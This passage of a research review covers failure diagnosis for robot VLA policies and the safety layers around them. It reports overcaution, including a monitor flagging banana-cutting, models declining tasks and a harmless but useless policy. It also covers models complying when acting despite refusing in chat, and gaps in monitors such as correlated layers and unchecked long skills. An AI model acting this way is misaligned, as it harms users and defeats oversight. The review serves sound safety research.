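| π0, without its earlier robot training | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo-Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Octo-Small | 31.5 | 13.9 | 1.6 |

The researchers call the difference between the first and last columns an intention-action gap. They conclude that a pretrained backbone gives a policy a general notion of what to do, but the policy then fails to carry it out. In the text, they report that most such policies have intention scores of 80–100% in every category, but SpatialVLA scored only 17.7% when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar.

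The conclusion also assumes that a robot near the right object has selected it. In the original scenes, the table holds only the object to move and its destination, so a policy could score well by reaching for the only loose object. The fine-tuned π0 had a correct intention in 99.0% of these trials. This fell to 82.9% with distracting objects, 89.5% with an indirect description of the object (such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for the carrot), and 38.9% with both. When the scene for the carrot task also contained a toy rabbit, the policies often moved the wrong object.

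A single frame is enough to earn credit for a correct intention, so an arm that passes the carrot on its way to the rabbit still gets it. The researchers therefore also counted attempts, in two case studies, in which the robot moved any object other than the one it was supposed to pick up. Even without such errors, approaching the carrot is weak evidence of a goal unless the arm still approaches it after someone moves it. The arm may be going to a familiar place, as with the two cups.

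A failed grasp is not clear evidence of poor skill either. Changing only the object's destination altered the grasping rate by up to 40%. A separate skill for grasping carrots should hardly depend on where the carrot goes next, unless the destination gets in the gripper's way. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that perception, planning and movement are tightly coupled in these policies. If so, the suite's own data are evidence against a clean division between intention and execution.

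### How a judge learns to recognise failure

An automated judge needs examples of failure, but robot datasets mostly contain successes. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created failure examples from successful ones. Their judge, also called Guardian, is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that checks a robot's plan before the robot acts and then checks each subtask. To check a plan, it receives the user's instruction, the proposed steps and a picture of the scene. To check a subtask, it receives the instruction, a description of the subtask, and pictures from before and after the attempt. It has no access to the policy's activations or to the robot's movement during the attempt. It writes out brief reasoning and then decides whether the plan or subtask was correct.

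For planning failures, a language model changed one object or destination in a correct plan, or a program reordered, deleted or inserted steps. For execution failures in simulation, the researchers altered the movement so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong object or left the right one in the wrong place. They could not alter recorded movements of real robots, so they changed the instructions instead. For example, they paired a recording of a robot moving a carrot with an instruction about another object. They also replaced some final pictures with the first picture, so that nothing appeared to have changed. The resulting dataset had more than 36,000 examples, about half of them successes.

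Guardian judged 77–86% of subtasks correctly on three sets of real-robot examples it had not trained on, compared with 77–80% for GPT-4o. It judged 70% of plans correctly in one set and 89% in another, compared with 67% and 85% for GPT-4o, although the 70% figure is based on only 30 plans.

These percentages measure whether Guardian detected a failure, not whether it identified the right kind. Pacaud and colleagues knew the kind of each failure in four test sets, so they could see which kinds Guardian missed. It detected 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of subtasks in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Among faulty plans, it did worst on those that named the wrong object, detecting 63% of them.

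Across these test sets, Guardian caught 76% of failed subtasks and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. On a robot that fails at one subtask in ten, the share of real failures among those it flags would be

$$\frac{0.10\times0.76}{0.10\times0.76+0.90\times0.09}\approx 48\%.$$

An engineer who sorted the flagged subtasks by cause would therefore be trying to explain many failures that never happened. Guardian's written reasoning can help somewhat in checking its judgments. In a sample of 300 judgments, the final answer always matched the reasoning, and most wrong answers began with an inaccurate description of a picture.

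The judge can still help a robot recover from failures. When a modular robot system retried or replanned after Guardian flagged a failure, its average success rate in simulation rose from 45% to 54%. This kind of recovery requires detecting the failure, but a hint about the cause can be imperfect.

### When the movement does not match the words

Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, concentrate on semantic misalignment errors, in which the robot does something meaningful that does not match the instruction, such as delivering soup instead of ketchup. In a control error, the robot fails at the movement itself, for example by letting a knife slip from the gripper.

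Each misaligned example pairs a recording of a successful movement with a different instruction of the same type. A recording of a robot lifting a blue block, for example, might come with "lift the red block". The judge receives the instruction and a single image that combines pictures from several moments. Three small classifiers, attached to different layers of a vision-language model, each cast one vote on whether the attempt succeeded, and the model's own answer counts as two votes.

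The judge correctly judged 90.6% of new pairs from the simulator that supplied its training data. Although it had trained only on misalignments, it also detected 89% of 400 failures in a different simulator, about 85% of which were control errors. But that test contained no successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. After further training on real recordings, the judge scored 74% on such recordings. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, scored 75% without that training. When Pacaud and colleagues tested the released judge on their three real-robot sets, it judged only 43–53% of subtasks correctly.

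I-FailSense outputs only "success" or "failure", so it does not distinguish misalignment from control error. Its training data are also poorly suited to identifying causes. The person who lifted the blue block presumably meant to lift it, and the movement became a failure only when the researchers changed the instruction. A model trained on such pairs can learn to detect a mismatch between instruction and movement, but the pairs contain no information about why a policy would produce one.

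Other detectors read the policy's activations. Grislain and colleagues describe one called SAFE, which predicts control errors from the final layer of a VLA. According to Pacaud and colleagues, SAFE is trained on the final outcome of each attempt, without labels for individual steps. It may therefore raise an alarm without showing which step went wrong. The ratings from the π0.5 success probes described earlier barely depended on which task the user had requested. A signal like that could warn the engineer about an unpromising scene but miss an arm competently fetching the wrong object.

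### Naming the cause in thousands of failures

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to a more detailed set of causes. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Some mainly require memory, such as tracking a part hidden under covers that change places. Others mainly require precise or timely movement, such as carrying loose balls on a tray. The rest require both, such as adding ingredients in a remembered order and turning down the heat at the right temperature.

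The researchers code each failure by its earliest unrecovered error, much as Wang and colleagues did for a modular system. Eighteen codes belong to four stages:

- Perception: for example, the robot misreads a light.
- Reasoning: it forgets an order, makes a poor plan or misunderstands the goal.
- Execution: it loses its grip or acts too late.
- Composition: it moves on without checking the result of its last action, or fails to adjust to it.

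Failures at the first two stages count as "mind" errors. Three other codes cover attempts that stalled, ran out of time or left too little evidence.

Fixed rules first classify the failures that can be identified from the simulator's records. A language model then classifies the remaining failures from the video and action history, and people decide the cases where it is uncertain. The researchers applied this procedure to three systems: G0.5, a VLA; InternW0, a world-action model; and GPT-6 Astra, a general multimodal model from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra chooses where the gripper should go, and a conventional motion planner works out the trajectory. The table shows the results in percent.

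| System | Failures | Mind, rules only | Execution, rules only | Mind, all failures | Execution, all failures | Composition, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 41.4 | 6.1 |
| InternW0 | 8,220 | 53.0 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 37.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 27.5 | 54.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 | 7.1 |

Huang and colleagues warn that the rules alone would overstate mind errors in the two end-to-end policies. It is easy to tell from the simulator's records that a robot chose an item the user had not ordered, but harder to recognise a motor fault. For G0.5, the rules classified 3,230 failures. Based on the published percentages, only about 17% of the other 5,240 were mind errors and about 47% were execution errors. The rules and the language model classified different failures, so the percentages do not measure how often the two would have agreed on the same ones.

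GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 34.6% of all attempts, compared with 8.7% for InternW0 and 5.9% for G0.5. Its advantage was greatest on the memory tasks, where it succeeded in 52.7% of attempts and the other two succeeded in 5.4% and 1.9%. The conditions favoured it in some ways, since the simulation paused while it computed its next action and it had more simulated time than the end-to-end policies.

GPT-6 Astra's failures are also easier to trace, because the log contains each position it requested and the planner's response. It often gave up after the planner rejected its requests, and most of the failures where it gave up count as execution errors. But the language model chose the rejected positions, so an engineer reading the same log could reasonably blame its spatial reasoning instead.

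### Reliable labels for parts that may not exist

Suppose a robot has the correct subtask, "pick up the ketchup", but picks up soup. Guardian's scheme makes this an execution failure, because the robot did not carry out a correct plan. Grislain and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to incorrect high-level understanding. In Mind2Act World, choosing the wrong object is usually a mind error. Even if people were trained to apply each scheme consistently, the three schemes would still classify this error differently.

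Their disagreement matters less in a modular system, where an engineer can look up which program chose the soup. The categories assume a division that an end-to-end policy may not have. A network that computes a target and one that retrieves a practised routine can produce the same movements, so judges can agree on a label that corresponds to no real part of the network.

Memory errors, which account for 924 of G0.5's failures and 1,011 of InternW0's, illustrate the problem. If a policy receives only the current images, it never stored the order that it supposedly forgot. "Memory error" then correctly describes what the task required and the robot lacked, but an engineer would have to add a memory because there is no faulty one to repair.

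Nearly identical behaviour can also receive different labels. In one task, the robot must press the button that matches a light. Of G0.5's 190 failures there, 90 are labelled as misreading the light, a perception failure, and 88 as not updating the response after the light changed, a composition failure. But a policy that mistakes the new colour for the old one will keep pressing the same button, just like one that fails to update its response, so video alone may not distinguish the two.

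Huang and colleagues describe their labels as a classification of errors, not a causal test. They plan to run some trials that supply the information a policy should have remembered and others that supply ready-made movements, and to measure how much each kind of help improves success. They have already made one comparison that does not depend on failure labels, repeating the same tasks with new clutter, surfaces and lighting. Four VLAs kept 86–94% of their successes on the movement tasks but only 28–41% on the memory tasks, so much of what looked like memory depended on how the training scenes looked.

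### One hundred failures, repeated four ways

Repeated trials can provide evidence of what caused a failure, beyond describing it. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, the robot repeats a task several times with the same grasp under slightly different conditions. If it usually succeeds, the method attributes an occasional failure to the later movement. If it usually fails and the object slips, the method attributes the failure to the grasp. The method discards unclear cases or divides the attribution between causes. According to the paper, its failure categories "need not correspond to mutually exclusive physical causes".

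An engineer can treat a VLA similarly. Suppose a simulated arm has to bring ketchup, with soup on the left, ketchup on the right and milk at the back. The engineer collects 100 failures (all numbers in this example are invented). The arm delivered soup in 60 of them, reached the ketchup but lost its grip in 25, and stalled before touching anything in the other 15.

The engineer now restarts each attempt from the same state four times. The first repeat changes only the random starting noise. In the second, the engineer swaps the soup and the ketchup, and in the third, the engineer asks for milk. In the fourth, the simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, which makes grasping easier without changing the initial picture. The table shows how many attempts delivered the requested object.

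| Original failure | Only noise changed | Soup and ketchup swapped | User asks for milk | Easier grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered soup (60) | 4 | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Lost grip on ketchup (25) | 6 | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Stalled (15) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| All (100) | 19 | 58 | 36 | 36 |

The totals are misleading. Swapping the objects raises successes from 19 to 58, but in 45 of those 58 the arm went left again, where the ketchup now was.

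A judge watching the original videos would probably give all 60 soup deliveries the same label. After the swap, the arm went to the same place in 45 cases, followed the soup to its new place in 12 and stalled in 3. The 45 cases support the conclusion that position usually determined which object the arm took. They also show that the arm can grip and carry ketchup from the left. Determining whether the arm remembered a place or replayed a movement would again require starting it from a new position.

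The 12 attempts that followed the soup could reflect a goal of fetching soup, a habit triggered by the sight of it, or confusion between soup and ketchup. Suppose 9 of them also delivered soup when the user asked for milk. Confusion between soup and ketchup would not explain those 9, but the engineer still could not tell whether they came from a goal or a habit. The other 3 delivered milk, as one would expect if the network followed the instruction but confused soup with ketchup. Three is too few to rely on, because the outcomes of some attempts in this group also changed when only the noise changed. The engineer should repeat each of the 12 several times before choosing a repair.

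For the 25 lost grips, the easier grasp raises successes from 6 to 22. If the arm also reached for the ketchup in 21 of the trials with swapped objects, these results and the 20 deliveries of milk would be good evidence that the arm was going for the requested object and that the problem arose around the moment of contact. They would not show that the fault was in motor control, because an arm that misjudges the bottle's position by a centimetre also benefits when the simulator attaches whatever its fingers touch. Either better vision or better gripping might fix the problem.

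The 15 stalled attempts succeeded about equally often under all four conditions, including the one that changed only the noise. None of the changes points to a cause, so the engineer should leave these failures undiagnosed.

The engineer should also repeat some successful attempts with the objects swapped. If the arm brought ketchup from the right before the swap but brings soup from the right afterwards, its earlier success depended on position too. Counting only failures would understate how common the problem is.

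## Safety rules and robot constitutions outside the policy

Developers can add layers of protection around a VLA policy without finding a goal in its activations. A language model, guided by written rules, screens the instruction and the plan. A monitor checks the robot while it moves, and the controller limits force and speed and prevents collisions. With these layers, engineers can try to stop a robot from handing someone a knife even if they cannot work out why it picked up the knife instead of a spoon.

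### Screening the instruction and the plan

If a user asks a robot to put a phone into a bowl of water, a language model can refuse before the arm moves. Current models often recognise such hazards in conversation but carry out the same requests when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that, across several models, the refusal rate for hazardous requests was 73–84% in text and 18–25% when the models controlled a robot. In tests on a physical robot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in any of 201 trials, although they refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, respectively.

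*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers the explanation that the control software repeatedly prompts the model for the next motion but never for a judgment on whether the robot should proceed. A separate safety check adds that question. But the paper tested its check with only one model and one robot, on recorded pictures from the start of each task, so it is unclear whether the check would catch a hazard that arises later.

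A good screen would also stop instructions that make no sense in the scene, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 image-instruction pairs for which a model should decline to act or ask a question. The best model did so for only 39.0% of them. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models usually chose a plausible one without asking. If a planner does this and chooses wrongly, the VLA receives a clear instruction to fetch the wrong object.

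### Writing a constitution

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in the prompt of the screening or planning model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) generates such rules automatically and tests them on a set of questions called ASIMOV.

The researchers started with images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposed a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the picture to match. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking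 up a chainsaw may be reasonable for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dining table.

The researchers also had Gemini turn injury reports from about 100 hospitals in the United States into test questions, such as whether to use a vegetable slicer without its guard. The rules in the robot constitutions came only from the pictures, but they still helped Gemini answer the injury questions. One generated constitution raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 94.7%.

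A program combines thousands of rules into a constitution by adding each rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. In the next step, automatic amendment, a language model invents a situation in which a rule leads to a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

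Sermanet and colleagues measured how often Gemini's judgement of an instruction matched that of human raters. To simulate a model with bad values, they repeated the test after telling Gemini to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. The table shows the percentage agreement.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
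| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 rules from pictures, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The best average with a constitution was 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without one, but most of the difference comes from the test with reversed values. In that test, the model without a constitution had no rules to apply and had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, while the others had to judge whether it violated the constitution. In the normal test, the gain was only 4.1 percentage points. Amendment improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. The best constitution is also as long as a short novel, so people would struggle to review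 it.

These figures all measure judgements about pictures and text, not robot behaviour. In a live video demonstration, the model correctly flagged using a knife on a hand, but it also flagged cutting a banana, because its rules protect fragile items. In a small test where an attacker had manipulated a driving model, a second model with a suitable constitution caught all seven harmful commands.

### Checks during the task

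Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, put a written safety policy in the planner's prompt and added three checks that use the same policy. One check reviews the instruction, another reviews each proposed action, and the last pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or pours something. For each check $k$, a fast model looks at the current camera images and gives a safety score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. The software allows the step if

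$$s_k>\tau_k,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that check. In one task, the planner proposed carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The action check rejected this, and the planner found a route around the laptop.

Zhu and colleagues tested general-purpose models that control a robot arm directly. They counted both actual harm and dangerous behaviour, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. In 276 simulated runs, LEASH lowered the harm rate of GPT-6 Astra from 11.2% to 0%, while the share of runs that ended safely and successfully rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. The harm rate fell from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, and from 9.1% to 5.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers did not test the components separately, so it is unclear how much the checks helped beyond the written policy.

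On a physical robot, four models caused no harm with LEASH in 13 runs each. That is a small sample, since a robot that causes harm in 20% of runs would still have about a 5.5% chance ($0.8^{13}$) of causing none in 13. All four models also failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Some declined to act, so part of their safety came from inaction.

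Other monitors check conditions that a program can evaluate. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that checks some conditions before each action and others after it. An engineer might require the workspace to be clear of people before a movement, and the gripper to hold the requested object after a grasp. If a condition fails, the robot halts and the monitor rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override the halt. LEASH instead returns control to the planner, which lets the robot finish more tasks but relies on the planner to choose a safer action.

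The controller provides the last layer. It can limit the arm's speed and force, keep the arm a minimum distance from people and steer it away from collisions. These limits have to work quickly. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to detect the person and stop. The robot must begin to react while the person is more than 0.8 metres away. In early tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna needed about 20 seconds for each safety check, long enough for the person to walk 32 metres.

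### Google's safeguards for Gemini Robotics 2

*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for a VLA that runs on the robot, recommends a similar arrangement for Google's own robots. It advises developers to use an embodied reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, and low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force. The hardware should also have its own safety mechanisms.

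In the full system, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and also acts as a safeguard. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that Google introduced with it in July 2026, tests how well a model does this while directing a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls from a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the model must monitor its surroundings. These tests concern what a planner does with a robot under its control, unlike the questions in the original ASIMOV.

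Parada's announcement gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refers readers to a separate safety technical report. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on two other benchmarks, one for following safety instructions and one for detecting people nearby. They also say the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. These are the company's own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work in fields such as healthcare or transport.

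Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. If three layers each missed 10% of hazards independently, 0.1% would get past all three. But if they relied on the same vision model and missed the same hazards, 10% would get through. A model that both plans the task and monitors for danger could create this problem, because one misperception might make both functions fail. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically independent "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body, but they have not built it.

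### A harmless instruction and the wrong object

Screening is least useful when a VLA receives one request and carries out another, which is the failure seen most often in tests. Suppose a wooden spoon and a knife lie in front of a robot, and its VLA has mostly practised picking up the knife in this scene. A user says "hand me the spoon", and the arm takes the knife. The table shows what each safety layer could do in this case.

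| Layer | What it examines | Could it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction screen | The request and the opening picture | No, because the request is harmless |
| Constitution in the planner's prompt | The planned steps | No, because the plan names the spoon |
| Monitor after the grasp | The object in the gripper | Yes, if it recognises the knife |
| Check before the gripper opens | The current camera images | Yes, but the arm has already carried the knife to the person |
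| Force, speed and collision limits | The arm's motion and contacts | Probably not, because the arm can move a knife slowly and without a collision |

The monitor compares the object in the gripper with the one the user requested. The result is the same whether the arm took the knife because the policy confused the two objects, repeated a habit or had a wrong goal.

The timing of the check matters more. If the planner calls the VLA with "hand over the spoon" as a single action, a monitor that checks only after each action will run when the person already has the knife. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LEASH leaves most hazards within long VLA skills unmonitored. An engineer could split the handover into a grasp and a delivery and check the gripper between them. The monitor could still miss the knife, since even the failure detector Guardian missed about a quarter of failed subtasks.

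Stopping the arm also leaves the cause of the unsafe action in place. A general-purpose planner can respond to a rejected action by choosing a different one, but a VLA with a strong habit will probably try to take the knife again. Someone may have to remove the knife from the table or retrain the policy.

A robot can act even when there is no instruction to screen. π0.5 reached for familiar objects even when Fang and colleagues left the instruction empty. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a robot should stay still by default when it has no instruction or cannot carry out the one it has. It considers four ways to suppress unwanted starts and concludes that none gives the policy a representation of whether anyone has asked it to act. An outside layer could partly enforce the stay-still default by blocking the motors until an instruction has passed the screen.

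### Training the constraint into the policy

Developers can also try to make the VLA itself avoid dangerous movements. According to *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a method called SafeVLA includes safety constraints in the policy's training. A standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected reward $R$ while keeping the expected cost $C$ below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[C]\le d.$$

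If a harmful episode costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, a limit of $d=0.01$ allows one harmful episode in 100 on average.

This approach can influence every part of a movement, including the moments between an outside monitor's checks. But the limit applies to an average over the training situations, so it guarantees nothing about a particular attempt in a new kitchen. The policy may also learn a shortcut instead of the intended constraint. If knives always lay on the right during training, it could learn to avoid the right side of the table rather than the knives.

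An engineer can read, change and test an outside rule without retraining the VLA. A constraint learned in training is part of the same weights as everything else, so it is as hard to identify as whatever the policy has learned to pursue. Some designs fall in between. For example, VLSA, which Zhu and colleagues cite, adds a constraint layer to an existing VLA.

### Whether bounded behaviour is enough

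These layers support the argument that a robot can be safe without having good values. Traditional safety engineering limits where an industrial robot's arm can go, how fast it can move and how hard it can push. These limits work the same way for a good policy, a bad policy or one with no goals. On this view, the difficulty of finding a separable goal in a VLA makes the robot harder to repair but not harder to make safe.

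The usual reply is that such limits cover only foreseen hazards. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid collisions and still put an electronic device in water. A factory can exclude many unforeseen hazards by fencing off the robot, but a household robot must work among people, pets, medicines and hot pans. Engineers could tighten the limits until almost nothing can go wrong, but the robot might then do very little. In simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, a commercial robot policy called the Dream API caused no harm in any of its 39 runs but completed the task safely in only 28.2% of them.

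General rules such as "avoid harm" cover more situations than specific ones, but a model has to decide what counts as harm. Sermanet and colleagues' results show how much then depends on that model. In the normal test, a two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person, amended once, produced 88.8% agreement with human raters, slightly more than the 87.7% for the much longer constitution with the best average. When the researchers reversed the model's values, agreement fell to 61.3% with the short constitution and 80.9% with the long one. A specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" depends little on the model's values, but it does not cover unforeseen hazards inside the fence.
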